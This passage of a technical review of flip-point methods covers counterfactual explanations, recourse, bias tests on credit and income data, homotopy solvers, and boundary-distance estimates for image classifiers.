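A restricted flip point is a flip point that differs from the input only in chosen features. If the only chosen feature is categorical, finding the point requires no optimisation, just one evaluation of the network for each alternative category. If the feature is continuous, bisection works. It starts with two values at which g has opposite signs, evaluates g halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of $1,000,000 to less than a dollar.

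Bisection finds a tie, but not necessarily the nearest one. Let g(a) = (1 − a)(2 − a)(5 − a), with the input at a = 0. Starting from the interval between 0 and 8, bisection converges to a = 5 and misses the ties at 1 and 2. If g has the same sign at both ends, bisection can't start, though there may be ties in between. Showing that a feature cannot flip a prediction requires checking its whole range.

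When the solver varies several features, it treats all the others as constants. Some choices of features produce meaningless records. Yousefzadeh gives the example of changing a person's income while holding net worth, a correlated feature, constant.

### A FICO applicant

Yousefzadeh dropped three FICO features that the others nearly determined and trained a network on the remaining 20. It classified 72.9% of the test records correctly. The first record in the data belongs to a person whom the network classified as a "Bad" risk. The closest flip point differs noticeably in five features:

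| Feature | Applicant | Relaxed solution | Integer solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts (months) | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last missed payment | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in last 12 months | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving burden (% of credit limit) | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Rounding would have turned 0.6 months into 1, but the integer solution has 0. The two continuous features also had to change again to restore the tie. The revolving burden falls by 24.5 points instead of 13.6, so the whole-number constraints substantially change the advice.

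The solution has two other problems. It gives the applicant 24 satisfactory accounts but barely changes the total number of accounts, which is 23 in the record. It also moves the last missed payment from two months ago to the present, although FICO asks for models in which a more recent missed payment never helps the applicant.

The coding of the data may explain this reversal. In the FICO data, −7 months means the person has never missed a payment, while −8 and −9 stand for missing information. Yousefzadeh treated every feature as continuous, which places −7 just below 0, the value for a payment missed this month. A network that learns to score −7 favourably may also score 0 favourably. Russell avoids this by giving each special code its own 0-or-1 input and adding constraints that allow either an ordinary number of months or one code. This expands the 23 original features to 56.

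Restricted flip points show which features, alone or in pairs, could change the prediction. No single one of the 20 features can do so, and only 29 of the 190 possible pairs can. Thirteen of these pairs include the number of months since the last credit inquiry.

One of the pairs casts doubt on the main result. Yousefzadeh tells the applicant that the prediction becomes "Good" with more than 20 satisfactory accounts and an average account age above 96 months. Taken literally, 21 accounts and 97 months would be enough, with the other three features unchanged. Both changes are smaller than those in the table. Either the two thresholds do not apply together, or the solver missed a closer flip point. A restricted flip point cannot be closer than the closest unrestricted one, so comparing them is an easy check on the solver.

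The explanation also combines an oldest account age of less than 110 months with an average account age of more than 179 months, which is impossible. A linear constraint that keeps the average below the maximum would exclude this combination, and another would keep the number of satisfactory accounts below the total number of accounts.

### A current bill of −$2,310,000

The first client in the credit-default data is a 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of $20,000 and a current bill of $3,913. The network, which is 81.8% accurate on test records, predicts that she will default. Yousefzadeh found that any one of four changes could reverse this prediction: a credit limit of $118,040, a payment of $24,750 two months ago instead of $689, the education category "other", or a current bill of −$2,310,000.

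The last figure means the card company would owe her more than 100 times her credit limit. It also means the network still predicts default when her current bill is zero. Yousefzadeh attributes this to the training data, which lack examples showing that a client with nothing to pay cannot default.

The failure at zero is a flaw because a zero bill is an ordinary input. The figure of −$2,310,000 is much less informative, because no training record is close to it and training therefore never compared the network's output there with an actual outcome. A network with the same accuracy but different initial weights could have its tie at a very different amount, or have no tie at all. If the search had kept the bill within the range of the data, it would have found that no change to the bill alone changes the prediction, which is more useful to a client.

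But bounds on single features do not guarantee a plausible record. The closest unrestricted flip point raises her payment two months ago to $17,213, although her bill for that month was $689. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of this kind, measures how far a proposed record lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, which is one way to detect such cases.

### Income record 53

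Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained another network on the Adult data and computed the closest flip point for training record 53, a person with an income above $50,000. The last column is calculated from their scaling:

| Feature | Record 53 | Closest flip point | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | $0 | $625 | 0.10 |
| Capital loss | $1,902 | $1,862 | 0.16 |
| Weekly hours | 60 | 59.8 | 0.03 |
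| Race | White | Asian or Pacific Islander | 2 |
| Work class | Private | State government | 2 |
| Marital status | Married, civilian spouse | Married, armed-forces spouse | 2 |

The continuous features are scaled to run from 0 to 100, but the category inputs remain 0 or 1. Switching a category changes one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which moves the point a distance of √2, or about 1.41. Changing weekly work by one hour moves it 100/120, or about 0.83. The three category switches account for a distance of √6, or about 2.45, and the continuous changes raise the total only to 2.51.

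Under this scaling, changing someone's race is therefore the same distance as changing their working week by 1.7 hours. Adding a year of education is a distance of 5, which is more than the √16 = 4 for switching all eight categorical variables at once, including race, sex, country of origin, occupation and marital status.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that race influences the decision and that this influence "should be questioned". If the solver found the closest flip point, we can work out how strong the influence must be. If race stays White and we make the other two switches, they add 4 to the squared distance. No continuous change shorter than 1.51 can then produce a tie, because the total distance would be below 2.51. A change of 1.51 corresponds to 1.8 hours of weekly work or a year and a half of age. The race input therefore affects the network's output here, but the result is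 compatible with a small effect.

If category inputs ran from 0 to 100 in the distance measure, switching category would by itself be a move of 141, so the closest flip point would rarely change race. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary call their scaling "suboptimal but illustrative" and want specialists in the application to choose the distance measure. The switch to an armed-forces spouse is also suspect, because the Adult data contain very few such people and the network had few examples from which to learn what the category means.

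### Choosing the distance

A common remedy is to measure each change relative to how much the feature varies in the data. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a student with an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9. With unscaled Euclidean distance, the nearest record with an average prediction had an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the nearest record for the same network and student had an exam score of 32.3 and a grade average of 3.8, so the explanation switched from grades to the exam.

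Russell divides the change in a numerical feature by its median absolute deviation, the median distance from the feature's median, because extreme values hardly affect it. For a 0-or-1 feature this measure is zero, which would make the distance for every switch infinite, so he uses a multiple of the standard deviation instead. Switching a feature then adds more to the distance if the category is rare. In the law-school data, 6% of students identified as black, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split category. Changing race therefore adds about twice as much to the distance as switching the evenly split category.

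Assigning a large distance to a change of race can hide bias. Russell observes that the earlier method of Wachter and colleagues, which did this, suggested changing race only for black students, and that a slightly weaker bias might never have appeared. A small distance can instead make race appear in explanations even if the network hardly uses it. How often closest flip points change race is therefore not a measure of bias by itself.

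### Testing for bias at a fixed race

A better test changes race and holds everything else constant. Russell's law-school model predicted that two students would do better than average, but when only their race was changed to black, it predicted that they would do worse than average. This is direct evidence of bias and doesn't depend on the distance measure.

When changing a feature leaves the prediction the same, the logit difference g still shows the effect. Yousefzadeh examined a 25-year-old Black man in the Adult data, whom the network placed in the lower income group with a softmax score of 0.9989. Changing his race altered this score by at most 0.0007. The softmax function is saturated here, so even a fall of 0.0007 would mean that g drops from 6.8 to 6.3.

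Yousefzadeh then kept the man's education at 11th grade and computed the closest flip point twice, once with his race kept as Black and once with it changed to Asian. Both solutions made him a married technical-support worker, but they differed in age and hours:

| Race | Age at flip point | Weekly hours at flip point |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| Asian | 32.4 | 42.4 |

Neither distance includes a change of race, so the distance such a change adds cannot explain the gap of more than nine years. When education was also free to change, the gap almost disappeared. This is much better evidence than record 53, although it concerns one person and depends on two local searches. If the search for the Black man missed a closer flip point, the gap would be exaggerated. Changing only the race to Black at the Asian flip point and evaluating g once could check this by showing how far g is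 from zero.

Comparisons between groups can also avoid the problem of how much distance a category change adds. Among people from Mexico, the closest flip point was male for 40% of the women but female for fewer than 1% of the men. Changing sex adds the same distance in both directions, so that distance cannot explain the difference.

Yousefzadeh also tested the method on a bias he had introduced deliberately. In the credit-default data, age was originally the least influential feature. After he removed 70% of the younger clients from the training set and retrained the network, age became the third most influential. He then added flip points that differed in age, labelled with the class of the original client, and retrained the network again. Age dropped to 11th, and accuracy rose slightly, from 80.83% to 80.9%. Because the distance measure stayed the same, the change in rank is meaningful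 even if the scaling was arbitrary.

Changing one input shows how the network uses it, but a network can also disadvantage a group through features associated with race, such as occupation. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue for more caution with counterfactuals about race and gender, because people disagree about what such categories are and what changing them would mean. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

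### Methods for counterfactuals and recourse

Recourse is advice on what a person could change to obtain a better decision. It needs stricter constraints than an audit, since nobody can act on advice to change race or become younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) handle this with a set A(x) of permitted actions for each person. As *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) summarises their method, it minimises the cost of an action a,

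minimise c(a) subject to w·(x + a) + b ≥ 0 and a in A(x),

where w and b are the weights and bias of a linear classifier. The set A(x) can fix a feature, allow only increases, or require whole steps. An integer-programming solver then finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists.

Russell also uses integer programming for linear classifiers, and his method produces several explanations by forbidding changes it has already suggested. For one FICO applicant with a "Bad" prediction, the only change needed was an external risk estimate of 72 in place of −9, the code for a missing value. If the search treated −9 as an ordinary number, the explanation would present the missing estimate as a very low score.

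The method of Wachter and colleagues works for neural networks because it needs only gradients. It adds λ(f(x′) − y′)² to the distance, where y′ is the desired output, and raises λ until the output is close enough. Russell points out that a large λ creates a narrow curved valley around the boundary, which makes the minimum hard for solvers to find. Fixing the categories by hand would also take about four million runs per applicant on the FICO data. A constrained solver avoids the valley by imposing the tie between classes directly, but like the penalty method it may stop at a local minimum.

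Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues (2020) obtain a guarantee in another way, by expressing the classifier and the constraints as logical formulas. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then decides whether any record satisfies all of them. Repeating this for different distances narrows down the smallest distance at which such a record exists. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes SMT and integer programming among the main approaches but describes deep networks as computationally challenging.

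*CONFEX* (2025) has the strongest result for finding the closest record among 2025 and 2026 work on neural networks with mixed features. Its baseline method encodes a ReLU network in an integer program and is guaranteed to find the closest permitted counterfactual if one exists. The encoding requires piecewise linear functions, so it does not directly apply to the erf networks of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary.

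Other recent methods sacrifice the shortest distance for other advantages. *ElliCE* (2026) replaces each one-hot group with a set of probabilities, optimises these together with the continuous features, then samples whole categories from them and tests the resulting records. It searches for changes that would work across many networks of nearly equal accuracy, which guards against advice that depends on one network's behaviour far from the data. *FlowCF* (2026) trains a separate model to propose changes to a few features, using only the classifier's predicted labels. It needs no new optimisation for each person, but its proposals are not guaranteed to be the closest.

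An exact solver would not have settled the question about record 53, because with the same scaling a change of race would still count as much as 1.7 hours of work. The solver could only confirm that no smaller combination of changes exists under that scaling.

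## Starting from an easier network, tested on income records

A homotopy method turns a hard problem into an easy one, solves it, and then changes it back in steps, starting each new solve from the last solution. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary apply this to the network itself. They change its activation functions and final biases until the input x lies on the decision boundary, then restore the trained network in stages, updating the flip point at each stage. On income records, this method often found closer flip points than ordinary solvers did, but it took about 27 times as long.

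### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In the digit and tumour networks, an erf neuron with weighted sum u and width σ multiplies the gradient by

d = (2 / (σ√π)) exp(−u²/σ²).

This factor is almost zero once |u| is several times σ, but it can be large near u = 0. For σ = 0.1 it reaches 11.3, and a chain of twelve such neurons with weights of 1 would multiply the gradient by about 4 × 10¹². So the same network can be almost flat at one input and extremely steep at another.

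"Vanishing" and "exploding" gradients usually refer to training, where the derivatives are taken with respect to the weights. Yousefzadeh shows that derivatives with respect to the input have the same problem, because they contain the same products of layer matrices. He also derives an upper limit on the input gradient: the product of 2/(σᵢ√π) over the hidden layers, multiplied by the norms of all the weight matrices. Widening every σ to at least 2/√π (about 1.13) stops the activation functions from contributing to an explosion, but the weights can still cause one.

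*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* reports vanishing gradients in image networks trained well past their best test loss. Far from the decision boundary, many gradients of the loss were exactly zero, which made a quick gradient-based search much less effective. Those networks mostly used ReLU, and the loss includes the softmax function, so softmax saturation probably explains part of the result.

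### Earlier homotopy methods

Dunlavy and O'Leary (2005), in *Homotopy Optimization Methods for Global Optimization*, minimise a difficult function f by starting from a simple function f₀ whose minimum they know. They combine the two as

h(x, t) = (1 − t) f₀(x) + t f(x)

and raise t from 0 to 1 in steps. At each step, a local solver starts from the previous minimum. Classical path following instead takes steps small enough to stay on one curve of solutions, and it needs special procedures where that curve ends, splits or turns back. Dunlavy and O'Leary's method may jump to another curve, which makes it simpler, but it guarantees only a local minimum of f.

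They tried the homotopy on five standard test functions for which an ordinary solver had missed the global minimum. It found the global minimum of one. On another, it lowered the function value from 5 × 10⁸ to 146, close to the true minimum of 88, but needed 7,675 function evaluations instead of 45. A second version also runs the solver from randomly perturbed copies of each solution and keeps several candidates. It found all five global minima, although one required much larger perturbations.

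The interior-point method is itself a homotopy, as *Probabilistic Homotopy Optimization for Dynamic Motion Planning* (2024) points out, because it gradually removes its barrier.

Researchers applied homotopies to neural networks long before the work on flip points. In 1996, Coetzee and Stonick studied how a network's error depends on its weights in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*. Their network had only two hidden neurons and learned whether two inputs have different signs, yet they found 488 points, including 136 local minima, where the gradient of the error, with a small penalty on large weights, is zero. They warn that most choices of homotopy fail because the paths run off to infinity or never reach a solution of the final problem. Relaxing one arbitrary error surface into another, a common engineering practice, generally gives no well-defined path. *Principled Curriculum Learning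 using Parameter Continuation Methods* (2025) is a recent example of training networks by continuation, another name for homotopy methods.

These methods deform the function they minimise. In the flip-point problem, the objective is always the distance to x, and the network homotopy deforms the constraint g = 0 instead.

### Building the easier network

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary start by choosing a small number τ, intended as the smallest derivative that any neuron may have. They used values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. From τ they compute

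γ = √(ln(2 / (τ√π))),

which is the value of t at which the derivative of erf(t) has fallen to τ. For τ = 10⁻⁵, γ is 3.41.

They then pass x through the network one layer at a time. In each hidden layer they calculate the sums u, take the largest absolute value, and set the layer's width to

σ = max(2/√π, max|u| / γ).

The first term keeps every neuron's derivative at or below 1. The second keeps |u|/σ at or below γ, so that no neuron is too far out on the flat part of its curve. The method then recalculates the layer's outputs with the new width before moving to the next layer, whose sums depend on those outputs.

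If this width exceeds 2/(τ√π), even a neuron with a sum of zero would have a derivative below τ, so the method gives each neuron in the layer its own width. With τ = 10⁻⁵, this happens only if some sum exceeds about 385,000. The published formula for these individual widths uses u where it needs |u|, so it would leave neurons with large negative sums saturated.

The formula for σ also does not use the trained width, so the method narrows the layer when training has produced a larger σ than the formula gives. Keeping the larger of the two values would prevent this and still satisfy both conditions.

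The method then changes the biases of the output layer as little as possible so that x becomes a flip point. For the predicted class c and a rival r, it solves

minimise ‖b′ − b‖² subject to f_c(x) = f_r(x) and f_k(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every other class k,

where b holds the trained biases, b′ the new ones, and the logits are those of the widened network with biases b′. This is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds its global minimum. With two classes the answer is immediate: lower the bias of c by half the logit difference and raise the bias of r by the same amount.

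A third class can complicate this. Suppose the logits of c, r and k are 3, 1 and 2.5. Moving c and r to their average would tie them at 2, below k. The smallest permitted change instead brings all three to 2.17. With the strict inequality that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use, the program has no exact solution in such a case, because k could always be a little closer to the tie.

After these changes, x is a flip point of the easier network at distance zero. Since x is a real record, it also satisfies the bounds and the one-hot constraints.

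### Returning to the trained network

The second stage restores the widths and biases in η steps. At step k, each parameter has moved a fraction k/η of the way back to its trained value:

σ⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ_easy + (k/η)(σ_trained − σ_easy),

and likewise for the output biases. For each of these networks, a solver computes the closest flip point to the original input x, starting from the flip point of the previous network. The last network is the trained one, so the final solution is a flip point of the actual classifier.

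With η = 1, the method is an ordinary solve that starts at x. More steps keep each starting point closer to its solution but require more solves. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary got their best results with η between 1 and 10.

### An example with one neuron

A single neuron shows how this works. Let the input be one number and let

g(x) = erf((1 − x)/σ) − b,

where b is the rival's output bias minus that of the current class. The trained values are σ = 0.1 and b = 0, so the only flip point is x = 1. The search starts at x = 0.

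The slope of g there is about 4 × 10⁻⁴³ in magnitude. Newton's method would divide g(0) = 1 by this slope and take a step of about 2 × 10⁴². A solver would shorten such a step, but the gradient gives almost no information about how far to go.

To build the easier network with τ = 10⁻⁵, we first note that the neuron's sum at x = 0 is 1. The second term in the formula for σ is 1/3.41 = 0.29, so the first term decides and σ becomes 1.128. For x = 0 to be a flip point, b must equal erf(1/1.128), which is 0.790. Five equal steps then lead back to the trained network:

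| Step | σ | b | Size of slope at the start | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.128 | 0.790 | | 0 |
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.632 | 0.38 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.717 | 0.474 | 0.80 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.316 | 1.49 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.306 | 0.158 | 2.93 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0 | 9.37 | 1.000 |

The slope is now large enough at the start of every solve. In the first solve, Newton's method goes from 0 to 0.64, then back to 0.44, and soon settles at 0.413.

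With only two steps, the first solve would have σ = 0.614 and b = 0.395. Its first Newton step would land at x = 4.5, on the other side of the boundary, where the neuron is almost flat. Even five equal steps can be too few. If the trained width were 0.001, the fifth solve would start at x = 0.968, about 32 widths from the boundary, and a computer would round the slope to zero. Reducing σ by a smaller amount whenever the next starting slope would be too small would avoid this.

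This example has only one flip point, so it tests only one of the two difficulties. It shows that the homotopy can cross a flat region, but not that it leads to a good flip point when there are several.

### The gradient bound

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary state that every neuron in the easier network has a derivative between τ and 1. The upper limit is correct. The lower one leaves out a factor of σ. Since |u|/σ is at most γ, the exponential in d is at least τ√π/2, and therefore

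d ≥ (2 / (σ√π)) · (τ√π / 2) = τ/σ.

For example, if the largest sum in a layer is 10 and τ = 10⁻⁵, the method chooses a width of σ = 2.93. The derivative of the neuron with that sum is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a third of the stated minimum. The error is harmless, since a width of about 3.08 would restore the intended value.

More importantly, the bound applies to one neuron at a time. The gradient of the whole network contains a product of the neurons' derivatives, and twelve neurons in a row with derivatives of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ would shrink it by a factor of more than 10⁶⁵. This is an extreme case, because neurons in a real layer with sums near zero have much larger derivatives, but τ still does not set a minimum for the gradient that the solver uses.

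A much larger width would help more. For a given sum u, the derivative is greatest at σ = √2·|u|, where it is about 0.48/|u|. For a sum of 10, this gives σ = 14.1 and a derivative of 0.048, roughly 14,000 times the value above. But the easier network would then be much closer to linear and would have to change more to become the trained network.

### One thousand income records

Yousefzadeh tested the homotopy on 1,000 randomly chosen records from the Adult test set. For each record, he compared the distance to the flip point found by the homotopy with the distance found by other solvers. For nearly 60% of the records, the two distances were almost the same. For most of the others, the homotopy's flip point was closer, by a factor of up to about 7. In very rare cases it was farther away, by about 5% at most. The other solvers found no feasible flip point for 1.4% of the records, while the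 homotopy always found one.

These results show that ordinary solvers are often unreliable on records that mix categories and numbers. A solver that returns a distance seven times too long overstates how much a record must change to alter the prediction, and its solution may also point to the wrong features.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest trying an ordinary solver first and using the homotopy if it fails. But the solver visibly failed only in the 1.4% of cases where it found no feasible point. In a much larger group, it returned a valid flip point that was farther away than necessary, which is hard to notice.

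Changes of category may explain the largest differences. With the scaling used for these data, changing a category adds much less to the distance than changing education by a year. A solver that misses a useful change of category must make up for it by changing age, education or hours, which quickly adds to the distance. The homotopy could help by changing categories early, while the network is still easy, though the test does not establish this.

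The homotopy's advantage does not seem to extend to continuous data. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, the homotopy and the packaged solvers almost always found the same flip point on images. Interior-point solvers found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images.

The homotopy took an average of 8.98 seconds per record, compared with 0.33 seconds for the other solvers. NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods* describes such methods as usually slower than ordinary ones. The number of steps cannot explain the whole difference here, because with ten steps, each would have taken 0.9 seconds, nearly three times as long as an ordinary solve, even though every step has a good starting point.

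Yousefzadeh concludes that the closer flip points are worth the extra time. Running an ordinary solver as well and keeping the closer result would add less than 4% to the time and remove most of the rare cases where the homotopy does worse.

### Spending the same time on more starting points

One homotopy run takes about as long as 27 ordinary solves, so it would be fairer to compare it with 27 solves from different starting points than with a single solve. If one start in ten leads to the closest flip point, 27 independent starts have a 94% chance of finding it. If one in fifty does, the chance is 42%. Solves from random starts may also take longer than solves from x, so fewer would fit in the same time.

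Dunlavy and O'Leary's tests allow a comparison of this kind, though on an artificial function of 100 variables. An ordinary solve from a random point found the global minimum in 20 of 100 runs and used 35 function evaluations on average. From these figures we can calculate how often repeated random starts should succeed with as many evaluations as each homotopy used:

| Homotopy steps | Plain homotopy | Random starts, same work | Homotopy with perturbations | Random starts, same work |
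|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 21% | 44% | 36% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 70% | 71% |
| 4 | 43% | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 36% | 76% | 98% | almost 100% |

The plain homotopy, which is closer to the method for flip points, does worse than random starts once it takes several steps. The version with perturbations does about as well as random starts. Small differences in the table mean little, because each success rate comes from only 100 runs. Random starts also have an advantage on this function, because solvers can reach its global minimum from a relatively large region. The region from which they can reach a network's closest flip point may be much smaller.

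Dunlavy and O'Leary's theory explains when a homotopy should be better. Let Vⱼ be the share of the search region from which a local solver reaches the global minimum at step j. If the steps are small and each perturbation is a uniformly random point, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)…(1 − V_m),

where the product includes only the steps at which the path to the final global minimum is already the best one. If all the shares are equal, this is the same as the chance for m random starts. The homotopy therefore needs the earlier, easier problems to have larger shares than the final one. Widening σ smooths the network and could well have this effect, but the income test does not measure it.

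### Where the path can fail

No theorem guarantees that the network homotopy reaches the closest flip point. *Modern Homotopy Methods in Optimization* (1988) summarises the theory of "probability-one" homotopies, which converge almost surely from an arbitrary starting point for certain classes of problems. Dunlavy and O'Leary cite such a result for minimising smooth convex functions, whose local minima are all global, but the flip-point problem is generally not convex.

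The flip point that the method follows can stop being the nearest. The two-neuron network from earlier,

g(x) = 3 − relu(x) − 2·relu(−x),

has flip points at 3 and −1.5, of which −1.5 is closer to the input x = 0.5. Shifting the bias turns the constant 3 into 0.5, so that x itself is a flip point. As the constant c rises back to 3, the flip points lie at c and −c/2. The method follows the one at c. Until c = 2 this is the right choice, but from then on the other flip point is closer. The path still ends at x = 3, the same wrong answer that an ordinary downhill search gives.

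A path can also split. For the parabola g(a, b) = b − a² and the input (0, 1.5), shifting the bias raises the boundary to b = a² + 1.5, which passes through the input. As the boundary moves back down, its lowest point is the nearest flip point until it is 0.5 below the input. After that, it is no longer a local minimum of the distance to the input, and two nearer flip points move away from it to the left and right, ending at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the closest flip points on the original boundary. The lowest point still satisfies the KKT equations, though, and by symmetry the gradient has no sideways component there. A solver that starts exactly at that point can therefore follow it down to (0, 0), which is farther from the input. A small random perturbation would be enough to move the solver onto a path to one of the closest flip points.

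In other cases, the flip point disappears. Let

g(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 4)/4 + b,

with the trained value b = 0.5 and the input x = 0. The bias shift sets b to −1. Raising b in five equal steps gives flip points at 0.18, 0.40 and 0.71, but at the fourth step, where b = 0.2, there is no flip point nearby. The solver slides to x = 1 and stops there with g = 0.2 and a gradient of zero. The trained network's only flip point is at about −4.08, on the other side of the input. The homotopy always found a feasible flip point for the 1,000 income records, so this failure seems to be rare on those data.

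Kungurtsev and Jäschke, in *A Predictor-Corrector Path-Following Algorithm for Dual-Degenerate Parametric Optimization Problems*, note that most path-following algorithms are guaranteed to converge only under strong conditions. Typically, the constraint gradients must be linearly independent at each solution. In the last example, this condition fails at b = 0, where two flip points meet at x = 1 and the gradient of g is zero.

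Some of these problems have partial remedies. Following several perturbed candidates, as Dunlavy and O'Leary do, helps when paths split and gives the method a chance to reach a separate piece of the boundary. *Probabilistic Homotopy Optimization for Dynamic Motion Planning*, which plans robot movements such as a back flip, avoids relying on a single path by searching at random over several homotopy parameters. The network homotopy could similarly restore the widths and biases at different rates, since there is no particular reason to move them together. Alexandr and colleagues obtain a stronger result for polynomial networks by following paths from all the roots of a simpler system.

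### ReLU networks

A relu neuron has no width σ to increase. Its derivative is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones, so active neurons do not saturate. But the gradient is exactly zero wherever every route from the input to the output passes through an inactive neuron. The bias shift still works for these networks, and a smooth function could temporarily replace relu. One choice is softplus,

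σ ln(1 + exp(u/σ)),

which approaches relu as σ shrinks to zero. For u = −2, relu has a derivative of 0, while softplus with σ = 1 has a derivative of 0.12. The derivative of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−u/σ)), without a separate factor of 1/σ. Choosing σ to be at least max|u| / ln(1/τ − 1) would therefore guarantee a minimum of τ for each neuron.

Another way is to train a smoother network from the start. Paiton and colleagues used ELU activations, which replace the flat half of relu with the curve exp(u) − 1, and found little effect on the accuracy of their image networks. The smoother activation makes derivatives more useful, but the flip points then belong to a different classifier, so this approach does not help with a relu network already in use.

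A third possibility is to replace relu(u) with max(u, αu) and lower α from 1 to 0, which keeps the network piecewise linear. At α = 1, every neuron passes on its sum unchanged, so the whole network is linear. If the bounds do not interfere, the formula for a linear classifier then gives the closest flip point exactly, and no bias shift is necessary.

In the two-neuron network, α = 1 gives g(x) = 3 + x, whose only flip point is −3. As α falls to 0, this point moves along −3/(2 − α) to −1.5, which is the closest flip point to the input 0.5. A second flip point appears on the right once α is below ½ and moves in from infinity to 3. For the input 2, the second point is closer, but the method still follows the first one to −1.5.

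The bias shift does the opposite and leads to 3 from both inputs. Running both homotopies and keeping the nearer result therefore gives the closest flip point in each case. This is not guaranteed for a larger network, whose boundary can have many more pieces than two paths can reach, but the two methods at least start from different problems.

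## Cheaper estimates and distance-limited attacks compared on ship and aeroplane photographs

Finding the closest flip point takes many evaluations of the network and its gradient, and the homotopy method repeats the optimisation several times. A single gradient evaluation at the input gives a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested this estimate against the flip points their solvers found. They also tested a search along the gradient direction and a distance-limited attack.

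The photographs are the ships and planes from CIFAR-10. The network has 12 hidden layers that narrow from 700 neurons to 40, with erf activations and about 1.65 million weights and biases. It takes as input 200 of each photograph's 4,096 wavelet coefficients. It classifies 84.05% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report that using more coefficients, or adding flip points to the training data, can raise this to nearly 95%.

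They measured Euclidean distances and checked that every flip point was a valid image, with each pixel within its permitted range. Their solvers nearly always agreed on these images, but the distances used for comparison could sometimes be too long because the searches all start from the image itself.

### The first-order estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derive the estimate by replacing g with its tangent at x:

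g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

The tangent is linear in δ, so the formula for a linear classifier applies to it. The estimate is therefore the linearised distance from the first section,

|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖.

For other norms, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes the dual norm of the gradient. This is the sum of the absolute derivatives if distance means the largest change in any input, and the largest absolute derivative if distance means the sum of the absolute changes. For the linear classifier g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 at (2, 1), these rules give 5/7 and 5/4, the exact distances found earlier.

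Elsayed and colleagues use the estimate during training to push the boundary away from the data. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses it to predict how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data. Both papers call the exact distance intractable for deep networks.

The estimate assumes that g keeps falling at its initial rate. Suppose a straight line in the direction of steepest descent first meets the boundary at distance T. Then g(x) equals T times the average rate at which g falls along the line, and therefore

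estimate / T = average rate / initial rate.

This ratio can be far from 1 even when the boundary is perfectly straight. Let u = 3a + 4b − 5. Each of the following scores is zero exactly where u is zero, so the closest flip point to (2, 1) is always at distance 1:

| Score g | Estimate at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| u | 1.00 |
| erf(u/5) | 2.03 |
| u + u³ | 0.34 |

The erf score is flatter at the input than near the boundary, so the estimate is too long. The cubic score is steeper at the input, so its estimate is too short.

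On the ships and planes, the estimate was usually too short, by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary and by a factor of 20 or more for some distant images. At those distant images, g (or whichever score the formula used) must have been falling at least 20 times faster at the start than on average. Saturation would lengthen the estimate instead, because it makes the initial slope too small, and so would using softmax scores in the formula. The paper does not explain why the scores started so steeply.

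The factor of 2 at the shortest distances is also puzzling, because the estimate becomes exact as the distance shrinks if g is smooth and its gradient at the boundary is not zero. In a steep network, the slope may have changed substantially within 0.01. The formula may also be mismatched. With two softmax scores, z₁ − z₂ equals 2(z₁ − ½), so dividing z₁ − ½ by the length of the gradient of z₁ − z₂ gives exactly half the correct estimate. This would explain the factor of 2 but still leave a tenfold error for the distant images.

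The estimate's error differs on other networks. The thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared the estimate with a more careful search on two groups of ten image networks, using 500 training images for each network. The average estimate was too long for all ten networks in one group and nearly correct in the other. In the networks examined image by image, the estimate was accurate very close to the boundary and generally got worse farther away. A correction factor fitted to the ships and planes would therefore make the estimate less accurate on some networks.

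More accurate distances did not help when the thesis ranked networks by their average distance to the boundary and compared this ranking with their test accuracy. The mean rank correlation was 0.24 with the first-order estimate and 0.19 with the most accurate distances. These errors matter more for a single image, where an estimate that is 20 times too short is a poor guide to how large a change the prediction can withstand.

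### Searching along the gradient

The estimate uses the gradient for both a direction and a rate of descent. We can keep the direction and replace the rate with a search, moving from x along −∇g(x) until g changes sign and then locating the crossing by bisection. In all three rows of the table above, this finds the closest flip point exactly, because the direction points straight at the boundary however g is scaled.

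For the ship and aeroplane photographs, the crossing was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point found. The search takes one gradient and perhaps a few dozen evaluations of the network, and unlike the estimate, it returns an actual flip point.

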